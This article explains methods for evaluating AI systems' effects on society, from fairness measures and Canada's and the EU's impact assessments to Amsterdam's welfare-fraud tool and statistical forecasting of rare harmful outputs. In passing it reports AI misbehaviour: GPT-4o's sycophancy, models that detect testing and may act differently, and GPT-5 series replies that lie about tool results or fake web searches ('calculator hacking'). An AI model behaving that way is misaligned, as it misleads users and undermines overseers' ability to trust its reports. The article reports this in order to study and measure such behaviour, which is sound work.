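# Evaluating AI systems whose behaviour is hard to forecast: methods for assessing their effects on society, and the limits of those methods

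## What makes an AI system's effects hard to forecast?

Evaluating an AI system's effects on society means finding out what happens to people when an organisation uses the system to answer, score, sort or advise them. Such systems include chatbots and tools that rank job applicants, flag benefit claims for investigation, or estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Companies, regulators and outside researchers evaluate them before release to judge whether they are fit for use, and afterwards to learn whom they have helped or harmed.

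Most software comes with a specification, so a tester can check a payroll program against the tax tables. AI systems often lack one. Most are built around a model, a mathematical function whose settings come from training on data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, writes text that nobody specified in advance. Even an AI system that applies a fixed formula and always gives the same answer to the same question can have consequences that nobody foresaw.

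*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described the problem early. It noted that a language model's average error falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), but particular abilities do not follow that curve. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Those models are long out of date, but evaluators still rely on the distinction between average performance, which is predictable, and particular abilities, which are not.

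### Four sources of unpredictability

Chance, open-ended use, changes after release and people's reactions all make effects harder to forecast.

A language model's output is often partly random. The model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software called a decoder often draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different 20-token continuations. Small differences in output matter more in an agent, a system in which a model can call tools and act on the results. Given the same message from a customer, a support agent might ask a clarifying question in one run, check the account in another and recommend handing the case to a human in a third.

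Open-ended use also makes effects hard to forecast. Users can type anything into a general-purpose model, and much of its value lies in answers they could not have written beforehand. Developers therefore release these models without having tried most of the inputs users will supply. The video game AI Dungeon, for example, used a version of GPT-3 adapted for fantasy role-play. Ganguli and colleagues describe how players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic, which gave them access to the whole of GPT-3.

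A system may also change after evaluators finish testing it. The data may shift, as when a new kind of claim reaches a fraud model trained on last year's claims, or the operator may alter the system. On 7 July 2025 xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok on the social network X, updated some code and unintentionally restored discarded instructions about how Grok should interpret users' posts. Grok then published extremist antisemitic material. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

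A system's effects also depend on how people and institutions adjust to it. Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs, gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Tailoring a letter to a job used to take effort, so employers treated it as a sign of a good worker. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after the tool arrived the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers turned to work histories instead. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, fitted an economic model to data from the same marketplace from before language models were widely used, then simulated a market in which written applications carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Real letters may keep some of their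 value, so the actual effect could be smaller. A test of the tool's writing would not have revealed this effect, because it does not depend on any fault in the letters.

### What "unpredictable by design" means

Developers choose to make AI systems both random and open-ended. They could have the decoder always pick the highest-scoring token, or limit a product to a set of approved answers, but for many uses they prefer variety.

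A model running on shared servers can answer the same question differently even with random sampling switched off. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts how Thinking Machines Lab traced this mainly to the number of requests a server processes together, which changes the order in which the machine adds numbers. The company's fix produced identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs but made the computation considerably slower. Much of the remaining randomness therefore results from operators choosing speed over reproducibility.

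Even a repeatable model, which gives the same answer to the same input, can be hard to forecast, because an evaluator does not know how it will answer an input that nobody has tried. Hydari and Iqbal add that fixing the random draws does not stop a web page or a database entry from changing between runs. "By design" also describes the outputs better than the consequences, because no developer designs a shift in the data or the way employers respond to a large number of good cover letters.

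### Model, deployed system and impact

A deployed AI system consists of a model and the software, staff and rules around it, and its impact is what changes for the people it is used on. xAI said that the faulty update behind Grok's antisemitic posts was "independent of the underlying language model", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. If so, the posts would have appeared even if the model had passed every test. Kolt (2024), in the *Washington University Law Review*, makes a similar point about much larger harms, such as damage to critical infrastructure or democratic institutions. He argues that these arise from the interaction of complex systems of people, organisations and technology, not from a single artefact.

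Tools with no randomness also have effects that are hard to foresee. COMPAS is a scoring tool that parts of the US criminal justice system have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. It uses 137 facts about the defendant, and race is not among them, though some may be correlated with race. The news organisation ProPublica compared scores with later outcomes, using data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had wrongly marked 45% of Black defendants and 24% of white defendants as likely to reoffend (its false positive rates). The developer replied that COMPAS satisfied another standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, use the dispute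 to argue that an audit needs an agreed criterion, since analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

### Forecasting rates instead of outputs

A chatbot's behaviour across a million conversations may be quite regular, even though nobody can predict what it will write next. Suppose it gives dangerous medical advice in 1 conversation out of 10,000. With *n* conversations and a rate of *p*, the expected number of bad answers is *np*, here 100, and the standard deviation is √(*np*(1 − *p*)), here about 10. In roughly 95 out of 100 batches of a million conversations, the count will fall between 80 and 120.

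The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and that the rate stays constant. But conversations are no longer independent if users share a trick online, and an update can change the rate. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss beforehand. A test of 1,000 conversations would produce no bad answers about nine times in ten.

The research area called *Predictable AI* focuses on anticipating outcomes rather than exact outputs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defines predictability as the extent to which one can anticipate a system's "validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. For example, a company that asks a model for a marketing speech wants wording it has not thought of, so predicting the text would defeat the purpose. The company would still like to know whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content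 and sell the product.

Systems with the same average performance can differ in how predictable their failures are. The same paper describes six hypothetical self-driving systems, each with an average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as roads get more winding and another as fog thickens, while others fail in ways that no simple rule can capture. An operator can keep the first system off mountain roads but has no comparable way to avoid these less predictable failures.

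### When evaluators look, and at what evidence

An impact assessment usually takes place before a system enters use. The assessors state whom the system may affect, how, and what they will do about it, based on plans, experience with similar systems and the views of people likely to feel the effects. Pre-release testing also comes early, but it examines the system's own behaviour: its answers to test questions, its accuracy on past cases or, in deployment simulation, the unreleased model's responses when real past conversations are replayed. Once a deployed system has a track record, an outcome audit can examine what happened to the people it scored, sorted or advised, such as applicants rejected by a hiring tool. Monitoring takes repeated measurements while the system runs, using logs, user feedback and incident reports.

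Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a March report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that controlled test environments "cannot account for real-world dynamics". A model may respond differently to the same input, and users interact with it in far more ways than testers can try before release. The surrounding servers, tools and filters add further variation. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may act differently in use. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers to record what practitioners find difficult, but it does not measure how often pre-release tests fail.

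A failure at OpenAI only partly supports the argument. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes had each looked beneficial alone. One of them trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The standard tests generally looked good, and a small number of real users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It began a full rollback three days after completing the release. Artificial conditions cannot explain why the user trial missed the problem, since the trial involved real use but OpenAI was not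 measuring sycophancy.

### The basic measures

An invented example with numbers makes the choice of measure easier to follow. A benefits office uses a tool to flag claims for fraud investigation and pays the rest immediately.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claims | 1,000 | 200 |
| Fraudulent claims | 50 | 10 |
| Claims the tool flags | 100 | 60 |
| Flagged claims that are fraudulent | 40 | 8 |
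| Claims paid at once | 900 | 140 |

Prevalence is how common something is in the population under study. Fraud has a prevalence of 5% in both groups (50 of 1,000 people in group A and 10 of 200 in group B). The detection rate is the share of true cases that the tool flags, which is 80% in both groups (40 of 50 and 8 of 10). Precision is the share of flagged cases that are true cases. It is 40% in group A but about 13% in group B, where 52 of the 60 people who face an investigation have not committed fraud.

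The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Here that decision is immediate payment, and the rates are 90% for group A and 70% for group B. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group, so group B's is 0.78. Under the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact. The rule's future is in doubt. The National Law Review reports that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's agenda projected final action in November 2026 to rescind interpretive parts of the guidelines behind the rule.

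The impact ratio can hide a large disparity between groups when the burden is rare. If the tool flagged only 1% of group A and 3% of group B, the selection rates would be 99% and 97% and the ratio 0.98, although members of group B would still face investigation three times as often. A real office would also have less information than the table gives. If it investigates only the claims the tool flags, it learns about the 40 and the 8 but never about the 50 and the 10, so it can calculate precision but not prevalence or the detection rate.

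### Allocative and representational harm

An allocative harm denies somebody a good or imposes a burden on them. Examples include a needless fraud investigation, a refused loan, and a mistaken high-risk score that counts against a defendant. A representational harm demeans or erases a group. Grok's antisemitic posts demeaned Jewish people. An image generator that drew every doctor as a white man would erase other groups, even if nobody lost a job or a payment as a result.

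Allocative harm is easier to count, because each claim or application ends in a decision about an identifiable person. A demeaning post reaches readers who may never have used the chatbot, and usually nobody records who they were or how it affected them. An evaluator can sample the outputs to estimate what share are demeaning, but this doesn't measure how many people were harmed. Rao and colleagues relay a related question from research on incident reporting, which is how a database of individual incidents can capture a harm that thousands of people share and that may be unobservable in any one of them.

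## What can an impact assessment foresee?

Impact assessors have no incidents to count or outcomes to audit, so much of their work is guesswork. Governments have tried to make it more systematic. Canada's procedure is among the most detailed, since it converts the assessors' answers into a score and imposes duties based on that score.

### Canada's questionnaire

A Canadian federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses software to make an administrative decision, meaning one that affects somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The rule also covers software that only supports an official's decision, according to the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central department that runs the scheme. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets out the current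 version of the assessment, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation.

*Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2025) gives the wording of the questions. Some are factual, such as who built the system, whether the algorithm is a trade secret and whether the input includes personal information. Others call for judgement. The department completing the assessment rates how much the decision could affect people's rights; their equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy; their health; their economic interests; and the environment. Each rating runs from "little to no impact" to "very high impact". The department also states how long the effects could last, whether it can reverse them, which groups they will harm most, and what happens to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks.

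Departments complete the questionnaire twice, once at the start of design and again before the system goes live. Several questions cover planned work the first time and completed work the second. For example, a department first states whether it will check the system's performance for clients of different genders, ages, races and disabilities, and later whether it has done so. It must publish the final results and review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

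The risk answers add up to a raw impact score out of 169, and the mitigation answers add up to a separate score out of 77. If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum (in practice, 62 points), the department deducts 15% from the raw score. Otherwise the raw score stands. The result, as a percentage of 169, places the project at one of four impact levels.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets the duties at each level. The table lists the main duties from the 2023 text. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*), so some details may have changed.

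| Level | Score | Outside review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | System may decide alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | System may decide alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human must decide | Deputy head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human must decide | Treasury Board |

From Level II upwards, the department must also tell clients that it uses an automated system and explain any refusal to the person concerned. At Level I, a general explanation on a website is enough. Staff training becomes more demanding as the level rises. Duties at every level include legal consultation, tests for unintended bias before launch, and monitoring of outcomes afterwards.

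### Scoring a benefits tool

Suppose the invented benefits office from the previous section, with its tool for flagging possible fraud, belongs to the Canadian government. The maximum score for each area below is real, but the office's scores are made up to show how the arithmetic works.

| Risk area | What raises the score | Assumed score | Maximum |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Project | Clients include disadvantaged groups; the public is watching | 13 | 22 |
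| System | An outside company built the tool | 5 | 17 |
| Algorithm | It finds patterns in data that are hard to explain | 7 | 15 |
| Decision | It concerns social assistance | 5 | 8 |
| Impact | A delayed payment can leave someone without rent | 34 | 52 |
| Data | Personal information comes from several sources | 32 | 55 |
| Total | | 96 | 169 |

A raw score of 96 is 57% of the maximum, which puts the tool at Level III. If the office earns 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers the score to 81.6, or 48%, and the tool drops to Level II. With 61 points, it would stay at Level III. Under the 2023 duties, that one-point difference determines whether a human must make the final decision and whether the deputy head must approve the tool.

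The office can lower its level later only by completing a new assessment, not by carrying out the duties that the level imposes. But measures it has only promised at the design stage count towards the 62 points, which is why the second round of answers matters.

In the earlier example, only about 13% of the people flagged in group B had committed fraud, against 40% in group A. The office can record such a gap in several places on the questionnaire, but only if it knows about it. The Secretariat instructs departments to choose the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit, but on risk questions an unknown answer adds as little as possible to the score.

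Public Services and Procurement Canada's completed *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* shows how the judgements work in practice. It concerns a prototype assistant for staff who resolve overdue pay cases, part of the backlog connected with the federal government's Phoenix pay system. The department used an older version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for mitigation. The assistant scored 54 for risk and 38 for mitigation. The mitigation score was just high enough for the deduction, which lowered the risk score to 46, but the assistant would have been at Level II either way.

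Questions about data contributed 31 of the 54 risk points. The five ratings of effects on rights, dignity, health, economic interests and the environment contributed a total of six. Drawing on several data sources and connecting to other computer systems contributed eight.

The department's individual answers are more informative than its total score. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although the cases concern whether public servants are paid correctly. It rated the effect on health and well-being as moderate, but its explanation was about staff, who would have less repetitive work and more job satisfaction. The low ratings may be justified, because staff would check the assistant's advice and could correct a wrong payment. But someone waiting for overdue pay might have rated the effects differently.

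The level also depends on the version of the questionnaire. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for one tool that handles Employment Insurance claims give it a raw score of 30 and place it at Level I. The *Results* for a similar tool, assessed under an earlier version, give it a lower raw score of 27 but place it at Level II. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the Treasury Board team that maintains the questionnaire describes it as a work in progress. The score is best read as a way of sorting projects into levels of scrutiny, not as an estimate of how much harm a system will do.

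### The European version

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which involves no score. The organisation that uses the system (the deployer) must carry out the assessment, not the company that built it. Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must do one before using AI for most of the purposes that the Act's Annex III classes as high-risk, including education, employment, public benefits, policing and migration, but not critical infrastructure. Any deployer must also do one before using AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance.

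The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, and for how long and how often. It must identify the categories of people and groups its use is likely to affect and the specific risks of harm to them. It must also describe the human oversight it has arranged and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It then notifies the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for such systems, of the results. The Act provides for a standard questionnaire, and the European Commission said in its 2025 proposal to amend the Act that guidelines with a template were in preparation.

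That amendment, the Digital Omnibus, became law in July 2026 and postponed the duty. Obligations on Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The assessment remains in the law despite pressure to weaken or remove it, according to *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Deployers may refer to the data protection assessment they have already done under privacy law, and EDRi fears that this could become a shortcut that leaves out other rights. A benefits office might, for example, handle claimants' data lawfully and still send investigators to one group far more often than to another.

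In Canada, a high score requires outside review and more senior approval. Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to explain what it will do about the risk and notify the regulator, but the article does not itself impose heavier duties when the expected harm is more serious.

### Who decides what counts as an impact?

Both procedures depend on somebody naming an impact before it happens. The Canadian questionnaire has a rating for economic interests because its designers thought of them. Someone designing a form for a cover-letter tool would probably not have asked whether employers would stop trusting cover letters, as happened on Freelancer.com.

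Metcalf, Moss, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, take this objection further by distinguishing impacts from harms. A harm is what happens to a person, while an impact is a construct that assessors use to stand in for harm so that they can measure it and hold someone responsible. Drawing on older practices such as environmental and human rights assessment, Metcalf and colleagues argue that impacts and the arrangements for accountability take shape together, which they call "co-construction". Assessors look for what an institution has asked them to report, and the institution then treats their findings as the system's effects.

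On this view, the pay assistant's form would be flawed even if its rating were sound, because the person completing it had to reduce a late salary to one of four grades of effect on "economic interests". The government then used the grade to decide how much scrutiny the tool needed. Consequences such as a missed rent payment or an argument at home did not enter the calculation. If the impact is a poor proxy for the harm, an organisation can manage the impact well without reducing the harm. Metcalf and colleagues do not conclude that assessments are useless, but they want the people who may be harmed to help decide what counts as an impact.

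Defenders of assessment can accept much of this, because their case does not rest on foresight alone. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, gives the procedure two aims. It should make organisations think about social effects early enough to change a project, and it should produce a record from which policymakers can learn. A form can serve both aims even if its predictions are mediocre. It imposes a delay, because a Canadian department must complete it before putting a system into production, and it assigns responsibility by naming the senior official in charge of the programme. It also requires disclosure. Outsiders can criticise the pay assistant's rating for economic interests only because the department had to publish the rating and its reasons.

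This reply seems right, but it depends on organisations completing the forms honestly and on somebody reading them. It is also a more modest claim about what assessments can do. An assessment that leaves a record for later criticism is worth having, but the evidence for that criticism will come from the first people the system harms. A better guide to how much an organisation can foresee with serious effort is a case in which assessors had money, expertise and a live trial to check their expectations against.

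### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department provides such a case. It spent several years and hundreds of thousands of euros on Smart Check, a tool meant to screen welfare applications and pick out those that merited investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its human caseworkers. The fullest account is Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, wrote its own tests, and city officials ran them on the real data and returned the totals.

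The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant's behaviour and characteristics. Gender and ethnic background were not among them, though the designers knew that other facts might act as proxies for them. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could not reject someone on the score alone but could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

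The model learned from the city's past investigations, which caused two problems the city could foresee. Caseworkers' judgements might have been biased, and the city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. The mix of cases was also unusual, because more than half of those in the training data carried the label, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on benefits.

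The city also had to define bias. It chose to compare groups by false positive share, which is the number of people in a group whom the model wrongly flags, divided by everyone in the group. It reasoned that the harm is a needless investigation, so that burden should fall evenly across groups. Lighthouse's figures for the first model show how much the assessment of bias depended on this choice.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
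|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the whole group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of the whole group wrongly flagged (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share wrongly flagged among those who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Share of flagged people who did not merit investigation (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, since a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often mistaken. The figures imply that, by the city's labels, about 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data merited investigation, and about 60% of the others. When groups differ this way, an imperfect model cannot equalise every measure at once. The city had to pick one measure, and in doing so decided which disparity would count as an impact.

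It then tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Caseworkers had shown different biases. They had wrongly investigated women more often than men and, if anything, non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones.

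The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data, so that some past cases counted for more than others. Among cases labelled investigation-worthy, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases it did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between the investigation-worthy label and facts that go with a non-Western nationality. The retrained model had almost the same false positive share for both groups.

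However, the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap in false positive rates also widened. The city had tried to correct only bias by nationality.

The city also presented the project to a participatory council of welfare recipients, the people the tool would score. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts that the council sharply criticised it. The city still went ahead with a live pilot. Reweighting can reduce a gap in error rates, but it does not address the objection that a city should not score welfare applicants at all. People involved in the project and outside experts still disagree about whether better methods could have saved it or whether some uses of AI are incompatible with human rights.

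From June to August 2023 the model screened every incoming application, now with real consequences. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The bias by nationality had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. The tool also failed to achieve its purpose, since the number of investigations mostly rose and each was about as likely as before to find something wrong. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot, and in autumn 2024 it ended the project.

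The city could have predicted part of this failure with arithmetic. Among Dutch applicants, the first model flagged about 44% of those who merited investigation and 26% of those who did not, and 60% of its flags were correct. If the same two rates held for 1,000 people of whom 70 merited investigation, using the caseworkers' 7% as a rough guide, the model would correctly flag 31 people and wrongly flag about 240, so only about 11% of its flags would be correct. Lighthouse likewise concludes that the pilot's threshold was too low, and adds that the city could easily have raised it.

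The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and Lighthouse does not settle on a cause. The evidence is limited because the city could not fully reproduce its earlier results when it re-ran parts of its analysis for Lighthouse. The model had also completely replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

Amsterdam's assessors had named the right kind of harm, needless investigation, and had looked for it in the right groups, but they could not foresee which of those groups would suffer it. They found out within months because they had chosen a measure in advance, ran a limited trial and kept counting results by group. This is a point in favour of assessment, although applicants were wrongly flagged in the process. Such testing is also unusual. Rotterdam told Lighthouse that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged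 vulnerable groups disproportionately.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

Finding out how often impact assessments are right requires comparing the predictions of many assessments, not just one, with what happened. Nobody appears to have done this for AI systems. Environmental researchers have, because governments began requiring assessments of dams, mines and power stations decades earlier. The United States has required them for major federal projects since 1970.

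Bisset (1984), in *Post-development Audits to Investigate the Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions*, examined four British developments whose assessments contained 791 predictions. He could check only 77 of them, about a tenth, and found that 57 of those were probably accurate, which is a respectable share. He could not check the rest because the wording was too loose, the project had changed or nobody had collected the data.

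American assessments had a similar weakness. *The Precision and Accuracy of U.S. Environmental Impact Statements* (Culhane, 1987) examined 239 forecasts from 29 statements. Few were clearly wrong, but fewer than 30% could be called close to the actual outcome without qualification. Many were so vague that a wide range of outcomes would have fit them.

*Auditing the Precision and Accuracy of Environmental Impact Predictions in Australia* (Buckley, 1991) covers only numerical predictions. On a scale where 100% means that the outcome matched the forecast, their average accuracy was 44%. It was 53% where the impact was no worse than predicted and 33% where it was more severe, which is when people most needed a warning.

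These results apply only loosely to AI. Unlike dams, AI systems receive software updates, and forecasters have no long-established models of their effects like those engineers use for the spread of water and smoke. Both differences suggest that forecasts about AI systems would be less accurate, but nobody has the figures. The problem of vagueness applies directly. A researcher could start with the assessments Canada publishes, but a rating of "moderate impact" on economic interests would fit almost any outcome, because it doesn't specify how many people will lose how much money, or by when.

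An assessor can write a prediction that later evidence could contradict. The benefits office might predict that in the tool's first six months it will flag no more than 10% of claims in either group, and that at least a third of the flagged claims in each group will prove fraudulent. The office might also commit to suspending the tool if either prediction proves wrong. It would need to record which group each claimant belongs to, and it would still learn nothing about fraud among the claims it paid without investigation. But in the example, the tool flags 30% of group B's claims and only about 13% of those are fraudulent, so the office would know after six months that its assessment had been wrong.

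## Can harmful behaviour be forecast before release?

Some chatbot developers already make checkable predictions like those suggested for the benefits office. Before release they estimate how often a new model will, for example, encourage self-harm or invent a fact, and after release they measure how often it does. The main difficulty is that the worst behaviour is usually rare.

### Why small tests miss rare events

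Suppose a tester samples *n* conversations and finds no harmful answer. If the true rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the probability of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the tester can rule out any rate that would make a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining rate satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

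If testers find no harmful answers in 1,000 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. After 100,000 conversations with none, the upper bound falls to 0.003%. At that rate, a chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day could still give 3,000 harmful answers a day.

The bound is weaker for a small community. If its members account for 1% of the 100,000 conversations, the sample contains only 1,000 of theirs, and the bound for them is 0.3%, a hundred times higher. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 1 of every 500 conversations with this community and never to anyone else. The full test would contain two harmful answers on average, and about one time in seven it would contain none.

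### Extrapolating from near misses

Evaluators can learn more from a small test by asking each question many times. If a model explains how to make chlorine gas once in 1,000 tries, a single try will probably not distinguish it from a model that always refuses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour.

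Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will include worse ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* reaches. Jones and colleagues found that −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks roughly as a power of *n*, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplies −ln *Q*(*n*) by about the same factor. This pattern is expected from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. The method fits a line to the ten highest values in the test and extends it to larger *n*.

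Suppose, for example, that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −ln *Q* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If it falls by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in queries, it reaches 5.2 at 10,000 and 3.9 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about 2% of the time, about 20 times as often as the worst query expected in a test of 1,000.

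To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made predictions from small subsets of the queries and compared them with results from much larger subsets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been very far off. However, many of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and only 34% of the forecasts were underestimates, which give false reassurance.

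Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less compute than sampling full answers. A smaller trial with sampled answers also gave usable forecasts, which in 75% of cases correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

Harmful behaviour that is very unlikely on any single query can still be likely to occur at least once across many queries. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

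The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distributions differ, which can happen because attackers adapt their queries to the model. An English test set supports forecasts about other English queries, but gives little reason for confidence about the same questions in Somali.

### Replaying real conversations

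Deployment simulation gets round part of this problem by using questions that people have already asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does it:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
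3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the list of categories and the grading instructions, have another model label every reply, and use the share of replies in each category as the forecast.
5. After release, label real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The automated graders make mistakes, but a consistent bias would affect the forecast and the outcome alike.

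Williams and colleagues applied the method to four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 11 categories of disallowed content, such as hate and harassment, and nine of misaligned behaviour, such as misreporting what a tool had returned.

The search for unlisted misbehaviour has succeeded once, in hindsight. GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, and an audit of replayed conversations would have found this before release. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur at a rate above about 0.003%, and their audit of some 700,000 real conversations found none. The rule of three would give a bound about seven times tighter for a sample of that size. They chose the looser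 threshold because they assumed the audit would reliably notice only behaviour that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

OpenAI's usual safety tests include "challenging prompts", real conversations selected because earlier models handled them badly. Williams and colleagues compared these prompts with deployment simulation, using categories that both methods covered and whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases. Deployment simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the challenging prompts.

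Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where those prompts had drawn no violations from any of the models and so could not predict a change. Without extremism, the scores are 9 and 7 out of 10, a much smaller lead.

Deployment simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

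| Category | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first column also serves as a simple forecast that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues had stated in advance that deployment simulation would beat this forecast. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better, partly because many rates barely changed between the two models. For calculator hacking, the simulation predicted a sharp fall, but the rate more than tripled, so the prediction was 21 times too low.

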